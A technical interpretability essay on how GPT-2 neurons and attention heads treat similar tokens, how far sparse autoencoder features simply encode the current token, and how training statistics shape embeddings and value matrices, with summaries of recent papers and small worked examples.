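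Neuron 704 responds to British and other Commonwealth English. Its 50 highest tokens include " London", " BBC", " NHS", " Labour", " whilst", " favour" and " colour". Its 50 lowest include " Texas", " GOP", " baseball", " gotten", " favor" and " color". Neuron 300 has the same 50 highest tokens, but the two neurons write to the residual stream in opposite directions, perhaps because this keeps their combined output from getting too large.

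The top tokens have little in common except the kind of text they occur in, and several aren't words. " recogn" is near the top, while " recognize" is near the bottom. This is probably because GPT-2's tokenizer has a single token for the American spelling but splits "recognise" after " recogn", which makes the fragment a sign of British text.

" Colour" and " color", on the other hand, mean the same thing but push the neuron in opposite directions. The two lists contain at least 15 such pairs, including " defence"/" defense" and " neighbour"/" neighbor". A similarity measure based on meaning would group the two spellings in each pair together, even though they have opposite effects on this neuron.

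Neuron 1621 responds to text about war. Its highest tokens include " battle", " troops", " German", " Japanese", " Army" and " prisoners", as well as " reg" and "iments", which together spell " regiments". An earlier list also included years such as 1917 and 1943, and " Sherman", the name of both an American Civil War general and a Second World War tank. Its lowest tokens seem related to the twenty-first century. The neuron may therefore respond to a mixture of war and older text. If so, the two ends of the list are a poor guide to how it responds to the thousands of tokens in between.

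" British" is in the top 50 for both neurons, alongside " London" and " favour" for neuron 704 and " German" and " Japanese" for neuron 1621. A single token can belong to several groups because each neuron multiplies the extended embedding by different weights.

*Positional kernels of attention heads*, a post on the same method, compares this to Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats every word as independent evidence. To tell British from American text, the classifier divides each token's frequency in British text by its frequency in American text, then adds up the logarithms of these ratios. If " colour" were 50 times as common in British text, it would add 3.9, and " color" might subtract about as much. A word equally common in both, like " table", would add nothing. This is why the bottom of neuron 704's list matters as much as the top. On this reading, tokens are alike for a neuron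 if they are similarly good evidence for the same kind of text.

The same reasoning applies to whole texts. Let p_t be the total weight that the average gives to token t in one text, and q_t its weight in another. The outputs of the six heads then differ by approximately

Σ_t (p_t − q_t) E(t)

A text on topology and a text on general mathematics share much of their vocabulary, and many of the words they don't share probably have similar extended embeddings. Unless the model gives topology words unusually large vectors, the two texts should have similar representations in the residual stream.

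The lists rely on an approximation of what the six heads contribute. Across 1,000 random web texts, the predicted contribution had a median correlation of 0.95 with the real one and left a median of 14% of the variance unexplained. The test used " the" as the current token at every position where it measured a contribution, so it doesn't show how well the approximation works for other current tokens. The approximation is also worse for unusual text such as the Bible, where it consistently underestimates what the six heads add to neuron 1710, which responds to religious text.

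Neuron 704 never fired on the calibration text, so that text can't explain its list. The topic labels are less dependable. Gibson had the language model DeepSeek R1 write them and told it to leave out neurons dominated by odd tokens. Gibson also excluded neurons whose lists reflected offensive stereotypes. The published set therefore makes the neurons look tidier than they are. Some labels still fit badly. For example, one neuron labelled as responding to medical symptoms has " showing", " suggests", " famous" and " surprising" near the top of its list.

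### When attention changes too

The limit at the start of this section assumed that swapping one token for another leaves the attention pattern alone. In a real run the swap also changes the key at that position. Suppose the weight goes from A to B, and let m now be the average of what the head writes for the other positions, using their relative weights. The head's output changes by

B (b − a) W_OV + (B − A)(a W_OV − m)

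The first term is the same as before, except that it uses the new weight. The second term doesn't contain b, so it can be large even if the head would write the same vector for both tokens. If the head in the toy model gives "dog" a weight of 0.4 instead of the 0.75 it gave "cat", coordinate 3 falls from 1.5 to 0.8, and the feature with a bias of −1 turns off.

The heads in GPT-2 small that attend to repeated tokens are an extreme case. If the current token is " cat", replacing an earlier " cat" with " dog" removes nearly all of head 5's attention to that position, no matter how close the two embeddings are.

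When attention changes, no single constant can replace s_1 for all inputs. A function is called Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than some fixed multiple of the change in its input. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that ordinary dot-product attention doesn't have this property, although multiplication by the value matrix does. The case where every token is a single number shows why. If the current token is 0, all its attention scores are equal and the head takes a plain average. Moving the current token slightly away from 0 gives more weight to the larger or the smaller numbers, and the average shifts by an amount proportional to the variance of the tokens, which has no upper limit.

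In the first layer of a trained model, the vocabulary is finite and layer normalisation keeps the vectors that the heads read at roughly the same length. There must therefore be some limit on how much the output can change for a given change in the input, but it may be too loose to be useful. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the known limits for inputs in a restricted region grow with both the sequence length and the size of the inputs.

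How much a key matters also depends on how the head spreads its attention. When a token with attention weight A gets a slightly higher score, its weight rises by A(1 − A) times as much. This factor is 0.25 if the token has half the attention, about 0.02 if it has 2%, and about 0.01 if it has 99%. The fixed-attention argument is therefore least safe for heads that divide their attention between a few positions. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) derives a limit on sensitivity that accounts for how the weights are distributed. In a large image-recognition transformer, this limit was closer to the measured sensitivity than earlier limits were, across all heads and layers. The test used images, so the numbers don't apply directly to language models.

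### Thresholds and later layers

ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs, but it can make a small difference look important. With a bias of −1, inputs of 1.1 and 1.5 give activations of 0.1 and 0.5, so the second goes from about a third larger than the first to five times as large. Two nearly identical tokens with inputs of 0.99 and 1.01 fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so a list of the tokens that activate the feature would include only the second. Very different tokens can also have the same activation, because all inputs below the threshold give zero.

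Even when a head writes nearly the same vector in two cases, the features that follow can differ greatly. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split English words that Llama 2 7B's tokenizer normally keeps whole into two tokens each, then compared the residual stream near the end of the model with that of the intact word. The model recovered "folder" well from "fo" and "lder", with a cosine of 0.94, but mostly failed to recover "food" from "fo" and "od", with a cosine of 0.51.

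When two words begin with the same token, the heads bring nearly the same vector to the second token of each. Across 6,254 such pairs, the outputs of the second attention layer had an average cosine similarity of 0.95. The baseline, from words with different first tokens, was 0.74, presumably this high because part of the output comes from the marker that opens every text.

Busigin and Pinter then copied individual components from the successful run into the failed one and measured how much closer the result came to the successful word. Copying the second layer's attention output closed 1% of the gap, and copying the output of the MLP in the same layer closed 53%. The MLP receives both the attention output and the current token, "lder" or "od", which arrives by the direct path and differs between the runs. The features depend on the combination of these inputs, so the larger effect doesn't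 mean that the MLP magnified the small remaining difference between the attention outputs.

For pairs that share their second token instead, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or", copying the second layer's attention output closed 53% of the gap. Almost all of this effect came from the value vectors at the first token. Copying queries, keys or attention patterns made hardly any difference, so treating attention as fixed is a good approximation for this task. The task is a favourable case because a head has few other tokens to attend to when the text is a two-token word after an opening marker. In a long text, a change in one key can shift attention to or from hundreds of other tokens.

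## How much of a learned feature is the identity of the current token?

The current token's embedding enters the residual stream whole by the direct path, while information about other tokens has to arrive through attention. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can therefore remove much of its reconstruction error just by having features that identify the current token.

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimated how many features do little more than represent the current token. They examined RES-JB, a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small with 24,576 features per layer, and concluded that 35% to 45% of the features reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of tokens.

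### Testing features with one token at a time

In the main test, Dooms and Wilhelm ran the model on the opening marker followed by a single token, for every token in the vocabulary, and recorded which features fired. In layer 8, 76% of the features fired for at least one lone token. They then checked whether these tokens predicted where the same features fire in longer texts. Among the features that fired for a lone token, the token with the highest activation was a correct prediction for 39%, and at least one of the tokens was correct for 66%.

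As shares of all the features, those figures are about 30% and 50%. The paper doesn't show how its headline estimates follow from them, so they are best treated as rough. A manual reading of the first 21 features in layer 8 supports the same conclusion. Nine respond to a single token, such as " told" or " example", and four to a small group, such as "weeks", "months" and "years".

A feature can depend on both the current token and its context, so firing on a lone token doesn't prove that a feature ignores context. A longer post on the same work, also called *Tokenized SAEs*, discusses SAEs whose encoders couldn't read the current token's own direction. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge normally fires on " Golden", " Gate" and " Bridge" in turn, given the words before. Features of this kind tended not to fire in those SAEs.

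### How close is the stream to the last token alone?

A feature that recognises the current token reduces the SAE's error only if stream vectors depend heavily on that token. Dooms and Wilhelm took about 38,000 prompts of 128 tokens and compared the stream vector at the last position with the vector the model produces at the same layer when given only the last token. The cosine similarity was high at every layer of every model they tried, including GPT-2 small and Gemma 2B. In GPT-2 small, the vector produced from only the last three tokens approximated the full-prompt vector well at every layer.

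High cosines could also come from a component that all stream vectors share, so ranking tokens by cosine is more informative. In over 20% of the prompts, at every layer, the last token's vector was closer to the stream than any other token's, counting variants in spacing and capitalization as the same token. Gemma 2B's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so a random guess would almost never be right.

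The lone-token vectors in this comparison are closer to extended embeddings than to raw ones, because all the earlier layers have processed them. They don't contain enough information to predict the next word well. Dooms and Wilhelm point out that replacing the stream with its short-sequence approximation would make the model's predictions much worse, even though the two vectors are close.

### Which tokens get their own feature?

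Common tokens tend to have their own feature, while rarer ones share a feature with tokens of similar meaning. For example, one RES-JB feature covers "solved", "addressed" and "resolved". Consistent with this pattern, in layers 5, 8 and 11 the SAE reconstructs the vectors of common lone tokens more accurately than those of rare ones, and with fewer active features.

How many tokens share a feature depends on the size of the SAE's dictionary. For SAEs of several sizes trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, Dooms and Wilhelm counted how many tokens strongly activated each feature when presented alone. Features responded to many tokens in the smallest SAEs, to small groups of tokens in medium-sized ones, and to particular tokens in the largest. This is a case of feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several specific ones.

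### A lookup vector for every token

If the current token is already known, the SAE doesn't need features to work it out. Dooms and Wilhelm therefore added a table with one learned vector per token. Writing L_t for the row of the current token t, the rebuilt vector is

x̂ = f W_dec + b_dec + L_t

The encoder, which computes the feature activations f, stays the same. Each row of the table starts as half of the lone-token vector, and training then adjusts it. The table needs a learning rate up to 100 times higher than the rest, partly because a row changes only when its token occurs.

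On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, these tokenized SAEs matched the quality of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features. Across layers 5 to 11, they reached the ordinary SAEs' final error 6 to 10 times faster, although the table made each training step 3–5% slower. Fewer than 5% of their features fired on any token by itself.

Pythia 1.4B, a larger research model, gave similar results. The table shows how much the model's prediction error rises when the SAE's output replaces the real stream vectors.

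| Layer | Ordinary SAE | With lookup table | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% | 41% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% | 32% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% | 22% |

The relative gain shrinks with depth, as expected if later layers depend less on the current token. But these SAEs were undertrained, with only 70 million tokens, and three layers are weak evidence of a trend.

A reader of the post objected that the table adds 50,257 vectors, so the tokenized SAE should be compared with an ordinary SAE that has that many more features. The researchers replied that a tokenized SAE with eight features per residual stream dimension (6,144 features) had a lower reconstruction error than an ordinary one with 64 per dimension (49,152). But the larger SAE was still improving slightly faster when the run stopped at 130 million tokens, and the researchers agreed that a full-length comparison would be reasonable.

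It is less certain that the remaining features are more interesting. In a blind test, Dooms and Wilhelm scored 20 features per SAE on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep semantics). The lookup table raised the average for one type of SAE from 1.7 to 3.0, but RES-JB averaged 2.5 without a table. In the tokenized SAEs, between 10% and 50% of the features never became properly active, which in some layers was twice as many as in ordinary SAEs.

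The learned rows can also be used to identify the current token. For a stream vector from the end of a 128-token prompt, the most similar row belongs to the exact last token 98% of the time in layer 5 and 88% in layer 10. With lone-token vectors, the figures are 77% and 35%. The current token is therefore much easier to recover than the simple comparison suggested, at least in GPT-2 small.

### Why do similar tokens share a feature?

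One explanation is that the model writes similar vectors for similar tokens, so a single direction can represent several of them. This would extend to the whole residual stream the earlier bound on how differently a head can treat similar embeddings. Dooms and Wilhelm attribute more to the SAE's training data. In a large collection of web text, they found about 2,000 short sequences that occur over a million times as often as an arbitrary one. An SAE that minimises its average error will fit these first, leaving fewer features for everything else.

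The second explanation partly depends on the first. The paper's SAEs were trained on texts of 256 tokens, and in each text only the first token after the opening marker has no other text before it. At later positions, a common token produces a different vector in every context, so its frequency matters to the SAE only because the model keeps those vectors close together.

A small calculation shows how frequency and similarity combine. Suppose two tokens have vectors of length one with cosine similarity c, each occurs N times, and only one feature can be active at a time. If they share a feature that points halfway between them, the squared error is (1 − c)/2 per occurrence. Separate features would remove it, so splitting reduces the total error by

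N (1 − c)

When two equally frequent tokens share one SAE feature, the reconstruction error this adds is the number of times each occurs multiplied by one minus their cosine. For two tokens with a cosine of 0.6, like "cat" and "dog" in the toy model, the added error is 400 if each occurs 1,000 times and 4 if each occurs 10 times. For two unrelated tokens that each occur 10 times, it is 10. An SAE with few features therefore reduces error most by giving the common tokens separate features and letting similar rare tokens share. Frequency can explain why rare tokens share features at all, but similarity is needed to explain why "weeks" shares with "months" and not with "Pier".

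The evidence suggests that sharing between tokens depends on both the model and the dictionary. Sharing changes with dictionary size even when the model stays the same, so it can't be a property of the model alone. But the rows of similar tokens also stay similar in the lookup table, where each token has its own row and doesn't have to share anything. The median cosine between a row and its nearest neighbour is 0.89. This is weaker evidence for the model's role than it seems, because the rows start from lone-token vectors that are already similar, and many nearest neighbours are presumably variants like "The" and " The".

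The most direct way to separate the explanations would be to retrain an SAE on the same model, using activations resampled so that every token occurs equally often. If uneven token frequency is the main cause, rare tokens should get their own features as often as common ones. If similar tokens still share features, the cause must be their similarity and the SAE's limited dictionary.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In one version they kept the trained embeddings, and in another they randomised those too. In both versions, the SAEs still learned features for one or a few tokens. These features didn't become less token-specific with depth, whereas features in the trained model do. When each occurrence of a token got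 a fresh random embedding, the token-specific features disappeared, although the text was the same. Token features therefore require a consistent vector for each token but no learned computation.

Heap and colleagues didn't report whether the tokens that share a feature are related in meaning. This could be tested by comparing their two randomised versions of the model, one of which keeps the trained embeddings. Random weights roughly preserve the similarity between embeddings, so "weeks" and "months" should still share a feature in that version. When the embeddings are random too, which tokens share a feature shouldn't depend on their meaning.

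A third test could adapt an experiment by Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025). *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* stud
ied features that fire on a large share of all tokens. They removed these features' directions from the residual stream and trained a new SAE. Few new dense features appeared, which suggests that such features reflect the model and not the SAE's training procedure. For token features, one could remove only what a group of similar tokens has in common, leaving the tokens' frequencies unchanged, and see whether a new SAE still groups them.

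Sparsity may favour token features even when the data is balanced. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, analyse an activation made of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", plus variation spread over many directions. When the dictionary directions are perpendicular, the usual sparsity penalty shrinks every coefficient by a fixed amount and sets any smaller than that to zero. If the amount is 0.2, a cue of size 1 keeps 0.8, but variation of the same total size spread over 100 directions has coefficients of about 0.1, so nearly all of it vanishes. The model is idealised, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, but it means that balancing the data might not be enough to remove token features.

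### Token features in larger models

Dooms and Wilhelm first presented their work at a 2024 workshop, and RES-JB is small by later standards. Newer studies cover models with up to 12 billion parameters, but none repeats the original measurement.

Ma and colleagues studied features that other researchers would classify as "reasoning" features because they fire much more on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary web text. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they took the top 100 such features and inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each one into ordinary text. This raised the activation of between 45% and 90% of the features. The effect was large for 23% to 66% of them in the main experiments, which used Gemma 3 models and a reasoning model based on Llama. The features came from middle and late layers, where one might hope to find features that represent something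 more abstract than words.

Another approach doesn't need any text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, read a feature's role from its weights. If u is the feature's column in the encoder and v its row in the decoder, they calculate two lists of scores, one per vocabulary item:

- u W_Eᵀ (treating u as a row), which shows which input tokens tend to switch the feature on
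- v W_U, with v normalised first, which shows which next tokens the feature promotes

A feature counts as token-related if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and embeddings and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. The cut-offs come from the median feature of one reference layer, so the trend across layers is more informative than any single percentage.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of features tied to input tokens is very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model. The share tied to output tokens starts near zero and passes 50% at the last layer. In Gemma 2, which uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, both shares are high in the first and last layers and lower in the middle. A late feature can therefore be tied to a token because it predicts that token rather than because it recognises the current one.

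The drop in Llama seems to conflict with the detection of the last token in every layer of Gemma 2B and GPT-2. The difference may come as much from the measurement method as from the models. Liu and Deng compare encoders with raw embeddings, so if the early layers rewrite a token's identity in other directions, the comparison will miss features that read the rewritten version. Replacing W_E with the lone-token vectors from each layer would show how much of the drop is due to this mismatch.

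Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, report far fewer single-token features. They searched 3.9 million features in six models and found only 364 in all of GPT-2 small, 331 of them in layer 0. But their definition is very strict. At least 12 of a feature's 20 strongest activations must be on the same whole word, and the second strongest activation can be at most 70% of the strongest. A feature that fires equally on every occurrence of " told" could fail the second condition. The layer-0 SAE reads the residual stream before any attention, when it contains only token embeddings and position vectors, so all of its features must depend on those. Yet only 1.35% of the features in that layer meet the definition.

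For other models, Cho and colleagues often use a different rule that compares decoder rows with token embeddings and selects at most the top 1% in each layer. Because of this cap, the counts can't measure how common token features are, but the selected features can be tested causally. In 178 of 208 layers, deleting a selected feature from the residual stream lowered the model's score for that feature's token more than deleting a comparable feature did.

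This effect is larger in later layers. In Gemma 2 2B, with Google's SAEs, deleting a feature lowered its token's score by an average of 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. Deleting the early features disrupted later layers about seven times as much as deleting the late ones. So early token features matter mainly because later layers compute with them, and they do little to predict their own tokens.

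## How does training make similar tokens write similar vectors?

A model starts training with random embeddings, so those for "cat" and "dog" are at first no more alike than those for any other two tokens. Training changes them only to improve the model's predictions of text, so any similarity they gain has to come from how people use the two words.

### Similar contexts, similar embeddings

The distributional hypothesis is the idea that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. Linguists usually credit it to Zellig Harris, who wrote about it in 1954. It is the basis of word2vec, a program that gives every word two vectors, w for the word itself and c for its role as context. word2vec takes pairs of words that occur near each other, adds k random pairs for every real one, and adjusts the vectors so that w · c is high for real pairs and low for random ones.

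In 2014, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which dot products are best for this task:

w · c = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c))] − log k

The program treats w · c as the log-odds that a pair is real. The correct log-odds are the logarithm of the number of times the pair occurs as a real pair divided by the number of times it occurs as a random one. If the vectors have enough dimensions, every dot product can equal this value, which is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words minus a constant. PMI is positive if the words occur together more often than chance would predict.

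If "cat" and "dog" had the same PMI with every context word, (w_cat − w_dog) · c would be zero for every context vector c. If the context vectors also span the whole space, the two embeddings would have to be equal. In practice, similar words have only roughly similar PMIs, and Levy and Goldberg knew of no formal proof that word2vec gives similar words similar vectors. Real embeddings also have too few dimensions to match every PMI value, and errors on frequent pairs worsen the objective most. On Wikipedia, with 1,000 dimensions, training ended 6% to 7% away from the best possible value of the objective.

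word2vec has no attention heads, so this explains similar embeddings but not what a head learns to write.

### The first steps of training a transformer

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh et al., 2026) derives formulas for a transformer's weights early in training. The model has single-head attention layers, a learned bias for relative position, and no MLPs, layer normalisation or learned embeddings. Each token enters as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in its own coordinate and zeros elsewhere, so the residual stream has one coordinate per vocabulary item and the vectors for any two different tokens have a dot product of zero. If two tokens write similar vectors into the stream, the attention weights must have created the similarity.

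In the paper, W_O is the unembedding matrix, usually written W_U, not a head's output matrix. The value matrix V has one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary and serves as the value-output product, so W_OV is a clearer name for it.

The formulas use three tables of corpus statistics. Let n be the vocabulary size, T the length of the texts, P(i) the frequency of token i, and P(i, j) the frequency with which j comes directly after i. The bigram matrix is

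B_ij = P(i, j) − P(i)/n

It compares how often j follows i with how often it would if every word were equally likely to come next. The interchangeability matrix is BᵀB, with entries

(BᵀB)_ij = Σ_k B_ki B_kj

An entry is large if i and j tend to follow the same words. In a collection of children's stories, the best matches for "happy" include "excited" and "proud", but also "sad" and "angry", so interchangeable words can have opposite meanings. Finally, the context matrix covers everything earlier in the text:

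Φ_ij = (1/T) Σ_t (1/t) Σ_m≤t P(token t + 1 is i and token m is j) − μ_j

At each position where the next word is i, the calculation takes the share of j among the words so far, then averages over all positions. The constant μ_j makes each column add up to zero. In the children's stories, "pond", "lake" and "water" have high values for "fish".

Suppose all weights start at zero and η is the learning rate. The first three steps of gradient descent then go as follows:

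1. The model gives every word a probability of 1/n. Its error at each position is the one-hot vector of the real next word minus 1/n, and averaging these errors over the corpus, grouped by current word, gives exactly B. The unembedding becomes ηB. The other weights stay at zero because their gradients pass through the unembedding, which was still zero.
2. W_OV gets its first update, η²ΦᵀBᵀ. The attention scores are still zero, so every position averages evenly over the words so far, and this even average is the source of Φ.
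3. The query-key weights change for the first time. Their gradient passes through both W_U and W_OV, so it had to wait for both.

As long as the predictions stay close to uniform, every step adds about ηB to the unembedding. The updates to W_OV grow in proportion to the unembedding, and 0 + 1 + … + (s − 1) = s(s − 1)/2, so after s steps

W_U ≈ sηB

W_OV ≈ (s(s − 1)/2) η² ΦᵀBᵀ

The second formula is the same for every layer. Im and colleagues prove that the error, measured as the square root of the sum of squared entries, is at most 3s²η² for W_U and 12s³η³ for W_OV. The proof also allows very small random starting weights, but it requires

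s ≤ (1/η) min(5/(8√T), 1/(12L))

where L is the number of layers. For three layers, texts of 200 words and a learning rate of 0.005, that allows five steps.

Even for those five steps the guarantee is weak, because the error bounds are absolute and the matrices are tiny. After five steps, the bound on the error in W_OV is about 0.00019, while the predicted matrix is 0.00025 times the size of ΦᵀBᵀ. For the prediction to be larger than the possible error, a single pair of adjacent words would have to make up at least 14% of all pairs in the corpus, far more than in any ordinary text. The formulas do become exact for a fixed number of steps as the learning rate shrinks, but experiments have to show whether they describe a realistic training run.

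### What the formula for W_OV means

When a head attends to token j, it writes row j of W_OV, which is proportional to e_j ΦᵀBᵀ, where e_j is the one-hot vector. The product e_j Φᵀ is a list of the words that come after j, whether directly or much later in the text. Multiplying by Bᵀ gives every word k a score for how well its usual next words match this list. The unembedding then multiplies by B, so the next-word scores change in proportion to

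e_j ΦᵀBᵀB

Attending to a token therefore raises the scores of words that are interchangeable with its usual successors. Two tokens that tend to precede similar words write similar vectors, even though their one-hot inputs are orthogonal. Viewed as an associative memory, W_OV stores a summary of the contexts that follow each token, with the token as the key.

Im and colleagues also describe the path from an attended token to the output as ΦᵀBᵀB. Their explanation of the value matrix alone is looser. They say it gives tokens properties similar to those of Φᵀ, after introducing Φ through its rows, which summarise the words before a token. The transpose matters because a head writes according to the columns of Φ, which summarise the words after a token.

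A corpus of six sentences is small enough to work out by hand:

- the cat sleeps
- the cat eats
- the dog sleeps
- the dog barks
- the car stops
- the car turns

There are nine different words and 12 pairs of adjacent words. "Cat sleeps" is one of the 12 pairs, and "cat" is the first word in two of them. The entry of B for "cat" and "sleeps" is therefore 1/12 − (2/12)/9 = 7/108, or 0.065. For "cat" and "barks", which never occur together, the entry is −2/108.

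For Φ, "sleeps" comes after "cat" in one sentence out of six. "Cat" is one of the two words before "sleeps", which gives a factor of 1/2, and averaging over the two positions where the model predicts a word gives another factor of 1/2. The product is 1/24, and subtracting the column mean of 1/108 leaves 7/216, or about 0.032.

The BᵀB entry for "sleeps" and "barks" is 0.0064 because both follow "dog", while the entry for "sleeps" and "stops" is −0.0005. "Cat", "dog" and "car" all follow only "the", so by this measure "cat" is as interchangeable with "car" as with "dog".

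The vectors that a head writes are different. Leaving out a common factor, the rows of ΦᵀBᵀ for the three nouns have these values in the coordinates for "the", "cat", "dog" and "car", and zeros everywhere else:

cat: (−12, 14, 5, −4)

dog: (−12, 5, 14, −4)

car: (−12, −4, −4, 14)

The cosine similarity is 0.79 between "cat" and "dog" and 0.03 between "cat" and "car". Multiplying by B gives the effect on the next-word scores, again without the common factor:

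| Attended word | sleeps | eats | barks | stops | turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 213 | 168 | 87 | 6 | 6 |
| dog | 213 | 87 | 168 | 6 | 6 |
| car | −12 | 24 | 24 | 186 | 186 |

Attending to "cat" raises the score for "barks" far more than the score for "stops", although neither word ever follows "cat" in the corpus. This happens because "dog" precedes both "barks" and "sleeps". At this stage, the model has a rough category of things that animals do, and it also predicts that cats bark.

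The factor Bᵀ can also remove distinctions, because the formula separates later words only to the extent that the words directly before them differ. Suppose each verb becomes "is" plus an adjective, as in "the cat is asleep" and "the car is parked", with the same pattern of repeats as before. Cats and cars still lead to different adjectives, and Φ still reflects this, but every adjective now follows the same word. The cosine between the vectors for "cat" and "car" rises from 0.03 to 0.99. In real text, "asleep" and "parked" also follow different words, so the loss would be smaller.

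### How well do trained weights match?

Im and colleagues first trained a three-layer model of exactly this form on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories, using a 3,000-word vocabulary and 200-word texts. With a learning rate of 0.005, the cosine similarity between the learned and predicted matrices never fell below 0.998 in 100 passes through the data, or about 3,200 steps, whereas the theorem covers five. A version with a vocabulary of 10,000 word pieces gave almost the same result over ten passes.

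At such a low learning rate, however, the model had not learned much. With a rate ten times higher, the match was still at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35, where 8.00 is the loss from guessing evenly among 3,000 words. The corpus statistics therefore remain a large part of the weights well after the predictions have stopped being uniform, though the weights also contain much else by then.

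The researchers also removed the predicted component from one matrix at a time in this second model. Removing it from the unembedding raised the loss to 8.29, which is worse than guessing. Removing it from a single layer's value matrix raised the loss to between 6.19 and 6.53, while removing it from a layer's query-key matrix raised the loss by at most 0.012. So the model does use what the theory predicts for W_OV.

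A real language model is harder to compare because its matrices act on a few thousand learned dimensions rather than on the vocabulary. Im and colleagues used Pythia-1.4B, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. They fed in each token by itself and recorded the residual stream after every layer. They then measured how the vectors of different tokens covary and compared this with the same calculation for ΦᵀBᵀ, using statistics from 100,000 web texts.

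Early in training, the match was strong in every layer, but it then weakened, starting with the earlier layers. The query-key weights, averaged over heads, also matched their predicted form early on, except in the first layer. Statistics from a second web collection gave very similar results for the token vectors.

This test provides less evidence about attention heads than the one on TinyStories does. A token with no other text can attend only to itself, so the test measures how the model represents each token, not what a head carries to another position. Leaving out the MLP's output changed the pattern of similarity in the first layer but made little difference in later layers. This suggests to Im and colleagues that the first layer's MLP plays the role the theory assigns to the value matrix. Similarly, the first MLP's output in GPT-2 small largely replaces the token embedding. Im and colleagues'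 result also means that the evidence for the first layer's W_OV comes from models without an MLP.

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, studied heads processing full texts. For every head in three Pythia models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters, they calculated the average vector the head writes for each token type and the average attention it gives that type. They then ran the models with these averages in place of the heads' real outputs. The replacement ignores word order, and they used it only when the current token was one of the 1,000 most common, which covers about 65% of positions.

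Up to about step 100, the replacement changed the loss by only a few thousandths, although the loss had already fallen by more than 3. The heads' real outputs were also close in direction to the averages, so the change probably wasn't small only because the heads did not matter yet. Average attention hardly changed before step 128, so Adler and colleagues conclude that the early learning happens in the values, MLPs and embeddings. This agrees with the theory, in which the query-key weights move last. The experiment doesn't test whether "cat" and "dog" have similar average vectors.

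### When the embeddings are learned too

In a real model, training can put the similarity into W_E as well as W_OV. The same reasoning gives the first update along the direct path. If the predictions are close to uniform, the errors grouped by current word again average to B, and gradient descent sends them back through the unembedding:

W_E ← W_E + η B W_Uᵀ

Training therefore moves the embeddings of tokens with similar next words in similar directions. In the six-sentence corpus, the rows of B for "cat" and "dog" have a cosine of 0.36, and those for "cat" and "car" have a cosine of −0.29. A random W_U with enough dimensions roughly preserves these cosines. Once two tokens have similar embeddings, even an untrained head writes similar vectors for them.

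*Context Staircase* (2026) measures the similarities between embeddings of the 200 most frequent tokens in a language model's training data, in training runs that start from small weights. These similarities first follow next-token statistics, and further structure appears later. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) relates the order in which such structure appears to the singular vectors of a data matrix. It also finds that the order depends on the loss. In one example with a weighted square loss, the model learns all the singular vectors at once.

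Other recent work asks what geometry the embeddings have after training. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from a matrix close to the PMI:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½ (P_ij + P_i P_j))

P_ij is the probability that i and j occur in the same stretch of text. Word-embedding models with d dimensions learn approximately the top d eigenvectors of the matrix M, each multiplied by the square root of the absolute value of its eigenvalue. If how often two months occur together depends only on how far apart they are in the year, the eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves. The first two coordinates of month m are then proportional to cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12), so the months lie on a circle. Large language models have the same circle in their internal representations.

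The circle remains even after removing every sentence that mentions two months, as long as the embeddings have a moderate number of dimensions. Many other words depend on the time of year, and how often each month occurs with those words is enough to recover the order of the months. Similarly, "cat" and "dog" can have similar embeddings without ever occurring together. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain a similar finding for analogies, which persist after pairs such as "king" and "queen" are removed from the corpus. Nava and Wyart extend this approach to hierarchies of concepts in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026).

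Next-word prediction may not be necessary. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) trains a small transformer to list which words have already appeared in a text. The trained model again has clusters of related words and a circle of months. The task doesn't require related words to be similar, but the model has only 768 dimensions for 16,000 words. The clusters probably form because words that often appear together can share dimensions with little loss of accuracy.

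Some of these accounts predict different similarities. M depends on the words before and after a token in the same way, whereas the early formula for W_OV depends only on the words after it. The two would therefore differ most for pairs like "cat" and "car", which have the same word before them but different words after them in the six sentences.

### Optimisers, frequency and later training

The order of events in the proof depends on plain gradient descent, in which a small gradient gives a small update. Most language models, including Pythia, are trained with Adam, which divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. Adam's first step moves every weight by about η, whatever the size of the gradient, so the powers of η in the formulas no longer apply. Real models also start with weights large enough for W_OV to receive gradients from the first step.

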